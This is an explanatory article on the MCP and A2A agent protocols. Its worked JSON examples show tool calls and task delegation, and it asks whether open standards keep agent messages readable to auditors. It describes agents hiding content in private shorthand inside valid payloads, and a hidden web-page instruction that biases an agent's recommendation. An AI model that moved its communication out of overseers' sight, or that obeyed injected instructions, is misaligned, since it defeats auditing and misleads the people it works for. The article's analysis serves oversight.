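# Model Context Protocol, Agent2Agent and whether open standards keep messages between AI agents readable

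## What are agent protocols, and what does it mean for a message to be readable?

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for messages between an AI agent and other programs, including other agents. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 to let one agent pass work to another. Messages in both are usually written in JSON, a plain-text data format, and both protocols rely on descriptions in ordinary language, so an engineer can often follow a log of the traffic.

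Agents don't have to communicate this way. Two language models could instead exchange the numbers they compute internally, or develop a shorthand that no person knows. Either change would matter to anyone who supervises, audits or debugs agents by reading their messages. The spread of open protocols might hinder such a change if their wide use makes it hard to stop using messages people can read.

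### Agents, tokens and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one; a model might split "unreadable" into "un", "read" and "able". The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A window of 200,000 tokens has room for a long novel, but the model's instructions, earlier results and list of tools must fit in it too.

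An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, the result goes into the context window, and the model proposes the next step. Many of these steps are tool calls: structured requests by the model to run a named function with given arguments. The current MCP specification, in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), uses a weather lookup as an example. Its core is short:

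```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}
```

The model only outputs these characters. A program outside the model recognises the request, looks up the weather and returns the answer as more text. The model can pick the right tool because the program that offers the tools supplies a list of them beforehand. In the example list on the tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026), `get_weather` has a title and a description in plain English.

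### JSON, JSON Schema and JSON-RPC

JSON represents data as names paired with values, inside braces, as in the weather call above. A value can be a string of characters, a number, true, false, null, a list, or another set of pairs. Software can parse JSON without guesswork, and a person can open it in any text editor.

A schema specifies which fields a message has and what type each must be, in a form that software can check. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema. In an example from the MCP specification, a record about a person must include a name, which must be a string, and may include an age, which must be a whole number no lower than zero. The record `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}` passes. `{"age": 36}` fails because it lacks a name, and a record with an age of -3 also fails. But `{"name": "xq9#"}` passes because the name can be any string.

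JSON-RPC adds a convention for asking another program to do something (RPC stands for "remote procedure call"). Under the specification from the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010), a client that wants 42 minus 23 sends this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "subtract", "params": {"minuend": 42, "subtrahend": 23}, "id": 4}
```

The server's reply is `{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "result": 19, "id": 4}`. The matching `id` shows which request the reply answers, which matters when a client has many requests open at once. A request without an `id` is a notification, and the server must not answer it. If the server doesn't have the requested method, its reply contains an error code and a short message instead of a result. JSON-RPC doesn't depend on a particular means of transport, so the same messages can travel over the web or between two programs on one computer. MCP requires JSON-RPC for all messages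 between clients and servers.

### The integration problem

Without a shared protocol, a developer who wants an AI application to reach a calendar, a code repository and a customer database writes a separate connector for each. Anthropic gave this as the reason for its new standard in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), saying that every new data source needed a custom implementation, which made connected systems hard to scale.

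If 20 applications must each reach 50 services, and each pair needs its own connector, developers must write 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. With one shared protocol, developers implement the client side once for each application and the server side once for each service, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70 implementations. In general, *n* applications and *m* services need up to *n* × *m* connectors without a shared protocol and *n* + *m* implementations with one. The gap widens as services are added, because a 51st service requires 20 new connectors without the protocol but only one new implementation with it.

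A thousand is an upper bound, because few applications need every service. Seventy also leaves out the work of deciding which functions each service offers and describing them. But the problem is real, and it goes well beyond office software. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for scientific laboratories and proposes its own protocol for them. At A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, the control software drives 28 devices of 16 types through adapters that engineers wrote by hand.

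Seventy implementations of a shared binary format would save as many connectors as seventy implementations of a text format, so the savings don't depend on readability. SiLA 2, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the most mature open standard for connecting laboratory instruments, uses Protocol Buffers, a compact encoding that a person cannot read without a program and the matching definitions. The integration problem explains why developers want a common protocol, but not why the messages should be text. One likely reason is that language models already take in and produce text, so text needs no translation at either end.

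### The main protocols

A protocol is open when anyone may read its specification and write software for it without asking the owner's permission. HTTP, the protocol of the web, is a familiar example.

MCP came first, on 25 November 2024. It connects an application that runs a model to programs that offer tools and data. Anthropic launched it with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems.

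IBM Research followed in March 2025 with the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which gave agents from different developers a common way to find and run one another. IBM Research's *BeeAI now has multiple agents* described the protocol as "pre-alpha". ACP then still relied on MCP, though IBM expected to separate the two.

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025, with support from more than 50 partner companies. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) presented it as a complement to MCP in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. A "client" agent formulates a task and a "remote" agent carries it out, even if the two share no memory or tools. IBM's ACP had much the same purpose. On 29 August 2025, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that ACP would merge into A2A under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

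AGENTS.md is a text file that gives coding agents the instructions for a software project, such as how to build it and which tests to run. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page dates the first saved version to 19 August 2025. The foundation says OpenAI created the format for its coding agent, Codex, and makers of competing tools then adopted it. The format has no required fields, and the sample on the AGENTS.md site includes lines as simple as "Single quotes, no semicolons". AGENTS.md carries instructions in one direction, from a project's developers to whatever agent works on the code, so it is closer to a convention than a protocol.

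There are many other agent protocols. Branscombe (2026) lists several in *The protocol proliferation problem*. Two of them share initials with IBM's ACP but are unrelated to it: the Agent Client Protocol, which links coding agents to code editors, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were engaged in a "land grab". Anyone whose argument assumes that everyone uses the same few protocols has to allow for this variety.

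### Envelope and payload

A protocol message has an envelope (the standard fields that route and label it) and a payload (the content it carries). In the subtraction request above, the version, method and `id` belong to the envelope, and the numbers 42 and 23 are the payload.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post announcing MCP's July 2026 version includes a fuller example, in which an application calls a tool named `search` with the query "otters". The HTTP headers, which are the labelled lines before the body of a web request, contain the protocol version, the kind of request and the tool's name. The body repeats the kind of request and the tool's name, and adds the application's name and version. All of these details are part of the envelope, while the payload is `{"q": "otters"}`.

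Under the July rules, every MCP request over HTTP must include the method and the tool name in its headers. A gateway, which is a program between agents and services that checks, routes and logs their traffic, can then forward or refuse a call without parsing the JSON body. This makes gateways simpler to build. It also means a company could route every tool call through a gateway and keep a complete record of which tools its agents used without recording what the agents sent to them.

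The specifications define the outer structure of a message strictly but leave most of its content open. JSON-RPC lets each method determine the content of its result, and MCP adds a field for the type of result but otherwise accepts any JSON object. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checked five protocols, including MCP, A2A and ACP, for built-in ways for a group of agents to reach a decision, and found that none had a message type for voting. Agents could still send votes inside A2A messages as what the paper calls "opaque payloads", which means only that the protocol doesn't define their content. A person could easily follow the paper's sample messages, one of which is an objection that there is no evidence of encryption, but A2A messages could carry content that no person could follow in the same way.

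### Three senses of "readable"

People use "readable" to mean three things. A message is decodable if someone can turn it into text, understandable if a person can tell what it means, and faithful if it reflects what drives the agent that sent it. A message can have one of these properties without the others.

Decodability is largely a matter of format. A draft of the transport rules for the Model Context Protocol requires JSON-RPC messages in UTF-8, the common standard for storing characters as bytes. Anyone with access to such a message, once past any encryption, can put its characters on a screen. Suppose that a purchasing agent uses a tool named `send_note` to send this to a second agent:

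```json
{"name": "send_note", "arguments": {"text": "q7 vex 11-4 / hold lime .83"}}
```

Every character in the note displays correctly, and if the schema asks for a string under `text`, the message is valid. The note is decodable, but a person who reads the log can't understand it, perhaps because the two models developed a shorthand while training together. The JSON Schema documentation says that a schema describes the surface structure of data, and that a complex format will probably need a second, semantic check written in a general-purpose programming language. Even that check might only establish, say, that a delivery date falls after an order date, and it would not show whether a person could understand the note.

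Now suppose the note is in plain English:

```json
{"name": "send_note", "arguments": {"text": "Choose supplier B. It delivers two days sooner."}}
```

Anyone can understand this note. But if the agent had earlier processed a web page with a hidden instruction to favour supplier B, and would have recommended B whatever the delivery times, the note would be decodable and understandable but not faithful. Studying the wording would not reveal this, because an agent that really had compared delivery times could have sent the same words. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the web page, or a second run with the two suppliers' delivery times swapped to see whether the recommendation changed.

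People can understand a message only if they can decode it into text. Whether a message is faithful, meaning that it accurately reports the agent's reasons, is independent of how easy it is to read. Fluent English might misreport those reasons, and a private code might report them exactly.

The consequences of abandoning readable messages therefore depend on which part of the message changes. An application that drops the shared envelope loses its connections, and in the example of 20 applications and 50 services, its developers would again have to write 50 connectors. Changing only the payload could be much less disruptive. Two agents under one company's control could keep every MCP or A2A field in order and fill the text with a private code, and a gateway that routes on headers would still work. This would not work with an outside weather service, which will return a forecast for "New York"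 and an error for "q7 vex".

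## What is sent when an agent uses a tool through MCP?

Suppose someone asks a travel application called TripPlanner whether to pack a coat for New York. TripPlanner can reach CityWeather, an MCP server that looks up the weather. Both programs are fictional, but the messages below follow the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026.

### Host, client and server

TripPlanner is the host, the application that runs the language model. Servers are programs that offer tools and data. For each server it uses, the host creates a client, a connector that exchanges messages only with that server. In an example from the architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, and a second when it connects to a server for files on the user's computer.

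A server on the same computer usually receives messages through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. This transport is called stdio in the specification. A remote server receives them through Streamable HTTP, a transport in which each message from the client is a separate web request. The JSON has the same format in both cases.

The host sends each tool call through the right client, so the model never connects to the server directly. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history and servers get only the context they need. CityWeather will receive "New York" but not the question about the coat. A log of MCP traffic will also lack the user's question and any reasoning that led the model to the tool, because both stay inside the host.

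### Discovery

The client can start with a `server/discover` request, which asks for the server's supported versions and features:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "server/discover",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "TripPlanner", "version": "3.1"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
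    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields are ordinary JSON-RPC. The `_meta` field gives the optional features the client supports, the application's name and version, and the MCP version. Here the client supports elicitation, so it can ask the user a question from the server. The long prefix distinguishes MCP's own field names from any that a company adds.

CityWeather replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
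  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
    "capabilities": {"tools": {}},
    "instructions": "Current weather for cities. Use city names, not coordinates.",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "cacheScope": "public",
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {"name": "CityWeather", "version": "1.4"}
    }
  }
}
```

A `resultType` of `complete` means the reply is final. The `capabilities` field shows that this server offers tools, and `instructions` contains optional advice, in ordinary language, for the model. The client may reuse the reply for one hour (3,600,000 milliseconds), and `public` means intermediate programs may store it for other users too. The server supplies its own name and nobody verifies it, so the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) page advises clients not to rely on the name for security.

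Every server must support `server/discover`, but a client may skip it. If the client then makes a request in a version the server doesn't support, the server returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client can try again.

Next, the client sends a `tools/list` request with the same `_meta` fields. CityWeather has one tool:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
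    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "get_weather",
        "title": "Weather lookup",
        "description": "Get the current weather in a city",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"location": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city"}},
          "required": ["location"]
        },
        "outputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
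          "properties": {
            "temperature": {"type": "number", "description": "Degrees Celsius"},
            "conditions": {"type": "string"}
          },
          "required": ["temperature", "conditions"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool in later calls, and the `title` is a label for people. The `description` explains the tool's purpose. The `inputSchema` defines the arguments a call must contain, and the optional `outputSchema` defines the data that comes back. A server can also attach annotations about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it changes data. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

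The server's list of tools can change over time and differ between users with different permissions. It must not differ between connections or change because of an earlier request. An auditor with the same permissions as the agent can therefore fetch the list and see which tools the server offers the agent at that moment.

### The tool call

The host combines the tools from all its servers into one collection and makes it available to the model, which chooses among them largely from their names and descriptions. In this case the model outputs a call to `get_weather` with the location "New York". The host intercepts the call, and the client for CityWeather sends this:

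```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_weather
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "TripPlanner", "version": "3.1"},
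      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    },
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": {"location": "New York"}
  }
}
```

The model chose only the tool's name and the location. Ordinary software added everything else.

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `Accept` | The two reply formats the client can handle: a single JSON object, or a stream of progress notices that ends with the result | Yes |
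| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | A copy of the version in `_meta` | Yes |
| `Mcp-Method` | A copy of `method` | Yes |
| `Mcp-Name` | A copy of the tool's name | Yes, for tool calls |
| `id` | A number or string that links the reply to the request | Yes |
| `name` | The tool to run | Yes |
| `arguments` | The tool's inputs | Depends on the tool's schema |
| `protocolVersion` | The MCP version of this request | Yes |
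| `clientCapabilities` | The optional features the client supports | Yes |
| `clientInfo` | The application's name and version | Recommended |

A server must reject a request that lacks a required `_meta` field. The "otters" search in the Model Context Protocol release announcement has `clientInfo` but neither of the two required fields, so a server that follows the final specification would reject it.

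The server must also compare the headers with the body and reject the request if they do not match. Otherwise, a caller could name a permitted tool in the header, which a gateway checks, and call a different tool in the body.

A server's developers can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page, a database tool takes a region as an argument, and the client copies its value into a header as `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`. A gateway can then send the query to the right region without opening the body. Headers allow only a limited set of characters, so a city such as São Paulo would appear there in Base64, an encoding that any program can reverse but few people can read at sight. The body would still contain the name in its normal spelling.

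The specification recommends, but does not strictly require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. When an application does ask for approval, that approval means little unless the user can understand the arguments. A user shown "q7 vex" instead of "New York" would have no basis for accepting or refusing the call.

### The result and its return to the model

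CityWeather looks up the weather and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "{\"temperature\": 4.5, \"conditions\": \"Light rain\"}"}
    ],
    "structuredContent": {"temperature": 4.5, "conditions": "Light rain"},
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The result includes the weather twice. The `structuredContent` field holds it as data that must match the tool's `outputSchema`, so a program can read the temperature without searching through a sentence. The `content` field repeats it as text for older clients that don't support structured output. A tool without an output schema can return `content` alone, such as the sentence "4.5°C with light rain". `content` can also include links to files, or images and sound encoded as Base64.

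The host then adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer about the coat. MCP doesn't specify how the host adds the result, so the host could, for example, shorten a long one first. A complete MCP log would contain the server's reply but not necessarily the text the model received.

A server can report a failure in two ways. If the client asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error with a numeric code. If the tool runs into a problem, such as a travel date in the past, the server returns a normal result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in `content`. The specification recommends passing such explanations to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again, which makes the text useful even when no person reads the log.

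### Resources and prompts

Servers can also offer resources and prompts. A resource is data, such as a file or a database record, that has its own address and that a client fetches with `resources/read`. A prompt is a reusable template for instructions to a model, and a client fetches it with `prompts/get`. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables, and a prompt with examples of how to use the tool. Messages for all three use the same JSON-RPC envelope, and each type has its own list request.

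### Asking the user a question in mid-call

Some tools need information that only the user has. Suppose TripPlanner calls a hotel server's `book_room` tool, and the available rate turns out to be non-refundable. The server can respond with a question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_rate": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
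        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "This rate is non-refundable. Book it anyway?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"confirm": {"type": "boolean"}},
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8fKq2mZx"
  }
}
```

The label `confirm_rate` is the server's own name for the question. The `message` is the text for the user, and `requestedSchema` defines the form of the answer, in this case true or false. If the user agrees, the client repeats the original call with a new `id` and adds two fields to its parameters:

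```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_rate": {"action": "accept", "content": {"confirm": true}}
  },
  "requestState": "v1.8fKq2mZx"
}
```

The `requestState` string contains whatever the server needs to resume the work. Only the server has to understand it. The client must return it unchanged and must not try to interpret it. Because the string passes through the client, the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* page requires servers to protect it against tampering if it affects access or business decisions.

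*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that before July 2026, a server asked a question during a call by sending the client its own request while the original call stayed open. Under the new arrangement, the first exchange ends with the question, and any copy of the server can handle the second call. A server may ask only while handling a client request, so every question follows from something the user or agent started.

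The Model Context Protocol post that announced the release candidate in May spelled the result type `inputRequired`, but the final specification spells it `input_required`. A client must treat any spelling it doesn't recognise as invalid, so developers who worked from the post need to check which one they used.

### Why the July revision removed sessions

Under the previous specification, of November 2025, a client first had to exchange `initialize` messages with the server, which could then issue a session identifier (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). This handshake let them agree on a version and a set of features. If the server issued an identifier, the client attached it to every later request in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the session identifier. MCP is now stateless, meaning each request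 contains everything a server needs to process it.

One reason was that a busy service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them. With sessions, either each client had to keep returning to the same copy or all the copies had to share session data. Now any copy can answer any request.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, gives several more reasons. The specification had never defined how long a session lasted, and applications differed. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until the user closed the program. If a shop's server stored a shopping cart in the session, a ChatGPT user would lose the cart before adding a second item. In a desktop application, all of a user's conversations would share one cart.

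Sessions also made it unsafe to reuse tool lists, because a server could offer different tools in different sessions. If an agent delegates work to 30 subagents that each use the same 10 servers, the subagents need 300 list requests with sessions, whereas without sessions the main agent can fetch 10 lists and share them.

The change makes traffic harder to analyse. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that a team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions. The server worked well, but the team couldn't track which clients were making which calls, so it adopted session identifiers. The `clientInfo` field doesn't fully replace them, since thousands of people may use the same version of the same application. The new specification reserves field names in `_meta` for trace identifiers, which can link a tool call to related work, but it doesn't require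 applications to send them.

Both versions will coexist for some time. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said the company was still rolling out support across its products.

### State as an ordinary argument

A server without sessions still needs some way to know which cart a customer is using. The recommended solution is an explicit handle, an identifier that the server creates and the model includes in later calls. In Alexander's example, the model first calls a tool that creates a basket:

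```json
{"name": "create_basket", "arguments": {}}
```

The result contains `"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"`. The model then copies this identifier into each call that concerns the basket:

```json
{"name": "add_item", "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "shoes"}}
{"name": "checkout", "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"}}
```

`sku` is the shop's code for a product. With a session, the second call could have contained only `"sku": "shoes"`, and the server would have used the session to find the cart. MCP has no special field for handles and treats `bsk_a1b2c3` as an ordinary string.

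Handles also let an agent keep several pieces of state apart. Suppose an agent sends subagents to different shops to fill one order. The subagents need to share a basket, but each needs its own web browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsers, and if they have separate sessions, they fill separate baskets. With handles, the main agent gives them all the same `basket_id`, and each subagent creates its own `browser_id`.

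Anyone who reads the log can see what a call acts on if the call's arguments include that information. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a server on which an agent first calls `select_environment` and then `tail_logs(100)` to see the last 100 lines of a log. The second call doesn't show whether those lines come from the live system or a test system, but it would if the environment were an argument. Moving this information into arguments also affects tools that used to appear only after another call. A database server could once wait to list its `query` tool until the agent had connected to a database, but it must now list `query` from the start and take a `connection_id` as an argument.

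A person who sees `bsk_a1b2c3` in a log can find the other calls that use this handle, but the contents of the basket remain on the server. Alexander recommends identifiers with no internal meaning, because models might try to guess a meaningful one such as `cart_user42`. In the terms of the previous section, the handle is decodable but not understandable by itself.

The design also depends on the model copying identifiers correctly. A model might get a character wrong, or lose the identifier when the host summarises a long conversation to save space. Alexander replies that models already carry file paths and web addresses through conversations reliably, and that a summary could just as easily omit what was in a session's cart. The second point seems right, but a server with sessions could still find the cart when the model no longer had any record of it. A server can help the model recover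 by offering a tool that lists existing baskets.

Handles also end up in chat histories, where other people may see them. A server that identifies its users should check on every call that the user is allowed to access the basket. Without this check, anyone who has the handle can use it, so Alexander recommends long, random handles that expire.

### Extensions and deprecated features

The July specification is accompanied by two official extensions, and a client and server use an extension only if both of them support it. Tasks is for long-running work. The server answers a tool call with a task handle, and the client uses `tasks/get` to check progress and collect the result. MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or chart, which the host displays in an isolated frame. Actions on the page reach the host as JSON-RPC messages and go through the same consent and audit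 steps as a direct tool call.

The revision also deprecated three older features, which will keep working for at least a year. Roots let a client send a server a list of folders the server could use. The Model Context Protocol changelog suggests passing folders as tool arguments instead. Logging let a server send log messages to the client. Servers should now write them to a local error stream or use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

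Sampling, now deprecated, let a server request text from the host's model. New servers should contact a model provider directly instead. This change probably makes that part of an agent's work harder to inspect, because sampling requests passed through the host, which could show them to the user or record them, while a server's direct exchange with a model provider doesn't appear in MCP traffic.

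## What is sent when one agent gives work to another through A2A or ACP?

An MCP tool call specifies one function and its inputs. Work for another agent is often less precisely defined. The second agent may need to ask a question, decline the job or spend several hours on it, and A2A allows for all three.

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of an AI agent that places an order when a shop runs low on an item. In the similar example below, a hardware shop's purchasing agent, StoreBuyer, asks the sales agent of a lighting wholesaler, BrightSupply, for a price on 400 light bulbs. Both agents are fictional, but the messages follow version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

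### Finding an agent for the job

StoreBuyer is the client, the side that requests work, and BrightSupply's agent is the server. StoreBuyer first fetches the server's Agent Card from a fixed address on the supplier's website, `https://brightsupply.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card is a JSON document that gives the agent's skills, addresses and security requirements:

```json
{
  "name": "BrightSupply Sales Agent",
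  "description": "Quotes and orders for lighting products",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agents.brightsupply.example/grpc", "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "https://agents.brightsupply.example/json", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
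  "securitySchemes": {"token": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "quote",
      "name": "Price quotes",
      "description": "Prepares a quote from a list of products and quantities",
      "tags": ["price", "quote", "lighting"]
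    }
  ]
}
```

Each entry in `supportedInterfaces` gives an address, a protocol version and a binding, which is how software encodes and carries the messages. BrightSupply prefers gRPC and lists it first, but StoreBuyer supports only HTTP+JSON, so it uses the second entry. StoreBuyer learns from the `securitySchemes` field that it needs an access token, which the shop must get from BrightSupply separately. The input and output modes are media types (also called MIME types), which are standard labels for formats such as PDF.

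StoreBuyer's model reads the skills, which are described in ordinary language, and concludes that this agent can prepare a quote. But an A2A request has no standard field for a skill, so the client describes the job in its message and the server works out what to do. An MCP log shows the tool's name in every tool call, whereas a reader usually has to read the message to learn which skill an A2A request was meant for.

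Clients can also get cards from a registry or from their own settings, and some copies are shorter than the original. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference describes a trimmed version with only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. A client with that copy would need the full card to find the security schemes. A server can keep an extended card for clients that have logged in. If BrightSupply listed a skill for contract prices only on that card, someone who collected public cards would not find it.

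The specification names the field for login requirements `security` in its sample card but `securityRequirements` in its table of fields. Software should ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so a client built from the table would skip the requirements in the sample.

### The request

StoreBuyer now sends its request:

```http
POST /json/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.brightsupply.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
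A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer example-token

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please quote for these bulbs, delivered by 30 October. Our terms are attached."},
      {"data": {"items": [{"sku": "LED-9W", "quantity": 400}]}, "mediaType": "application/json"},
      {"url": "https://storebuyer.example/terms.pdf", "filename": "terms.pdf", "mediaType": "application/pdf"}
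    ]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

`ROLE_USER` means only that the message goes from client to server. Here a language model wrote the message, so the label in a log isn't evidence that a person was involved.

The content is in `parts`. Each part holds exactly one of four things: `text`, structured `data`, a `url` that points to a file, or the `raw` bytes of a file, which appear in JSON as Base64. StoreBuyer sends a link to its terms, so a log of this message would contain the address of the PDF but not the terms. The shop could later put a different document at the same address.

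The `data` part can hold any JSON value. An MCP server publishes a schema for each tool's arguments, but an A2A skill specifies only the media types it accepts. A2A doesn't define `sku` or `quantity`, so the two companies must agree on these names beforehand, or BrightSupply's model must work out what they mean. A client can still ask for a particular structure in the reply. In one example in the specification, a client requests a list of IT support tickets and attaches a JSON Schema for the answer as metadata.

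BrightSupply's server creates a task and replies:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-881",
    "contextId": "ctx-40",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING", "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:30:00Z"}
  }
}
```

The server generates both identifiers. `task-881` refers to this quote, while `ctx-40` can link several tasks in one conversation.

The reply came at once because StoreBuyer set `returnImmediately` to true. By default, the server doesn't answer until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, considers this default sensible for a five-second answer but likely to cause timeouts on longer jobs. For a simple question, such as whether BrightSupply sells light bulbs, the server can return a single message without creating a task.

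### The states of a task

A task is always in one of nine states. Each name in the table has the prefix `TASK_STATE_` in the actual messages.

| State | Meaning for the quote | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | BrightSupply has acknowledged the request | Yes |
| `WORKING` | The agent is preparing the quote | Yes |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more information | Yes, after a reply |
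| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs authorisation, such as permission for a credit check | Yes, after authorisation |
| `COMPLETED` | The quote is ready | No |
| `FAILED` | An error ended the work | No |
| `CANCELED` | The task stopped before completion | No |
| `REJECTED` | The agent declined the job | No |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | Unknown |

If StoreBuyer sends another message to a task that has ended, the server returns an error. To ask for a revised quote, StoreBuyer starts a new task with the same `contextId` and can list `task-881` as a related task.

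Because failure and rejection are separate states, someone reading a log can tell a technical fault from a refusal. The log may not show why the agent refused, since the message that accompanies a state is usually optional.

When a task is in `AUTH_REQUIRED`, the server must explain what it needs unless the two sides have already arranged this another way. If StoreBuyer is itself working for a budgeting agent, it can put its own task into `AUTH_REQUIRED` to pass BrightSupply's request up the chain until it reaches a person. The credential normally goes to BrightSupply through a separate secure channel so that the other agents in the chain can't see it. BrightSupply may then resume work without another A2A message from the client, so the log would show the request for authorisation but might not show who granted it.

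### A request for more information

BrightSupply sells the bulbs in two versions and needs to know which one the shop wants. When StoreBuyer next checks the task, it receives this:

```json
{
  "id": "task-881",
  "contextId": "ctx-40",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-2",
      "contextId": "ctx-40",
      "taskId": "task-881",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
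      "parts": [{"text": "Do you need dimmable bulbs? They cost 0.40 euros more each."}]
    }
  }
}
```

StoreBuyer answers with a new message that contains the task's identifier:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-3",
    "taskId": "task-881",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Yes, dimmable."}]
  }
}
```

The message would be the same whether StoreBuyer's model chose the dimmable bulbs by itself or asked the shop's manager. To find out who approved the extra 160 euros, an auditor would have to look at StoreBuyer's own records.

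### Following the work, and keeping a record of it

A client can poll the server, requesting the task's state at regular intervals. Polling every 10 seconds during a 20-minute job takes 120 requests. If the server supports streaming, the client can instead keep one connection open and receive each change as it happens. For jobs that outlast a connection, the client can register a web address, and the server posts updates to it. These posts always contain plain JSON, even if the two agents otherwise communicate through gRPC.

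An auditor may not be able to recover the whole exchange by fetching the task afterwards. Which messages stay in the task's history depends on the server, which might discard BrightSupply's question about dimmable bulbs once StoreBuyer has answered. A client that loses its streaming connection can also miss updates. The specification therefore says that agents must not rely on messages to deliver critical information. A company that wants a full record has to save the messages as they are sent.

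Version 1.0 added a `ListTasks` operation, so a client that has lost a task's identifier can list the tasks it has permission to see, most recently updated first. The list leaves out the finished work from each task unless the client asks for it.

### The returned artifact

The result of a task is called an artifact. A2A separates artifacts from messages so that a client can tell the finished work from the discussion about it. Once the quote is ready, the task looks like this:

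```json
{
  "id": "task-881",
  "contextId": "ctx-40",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "quote-1182",
      "name": "Quote for LED bulbs",
      "parts": [
        {"text": "400 dimmable 9 W bulbs at €2.75 each. Total €1,100, delivered on 28 October."},
        {"data": {"sku": "LED-9W-D", "quantity": 400, "unitPrice": 2.75, "total": 1100, "currency": "EUR"}, "mediaType": "application/json"}
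      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

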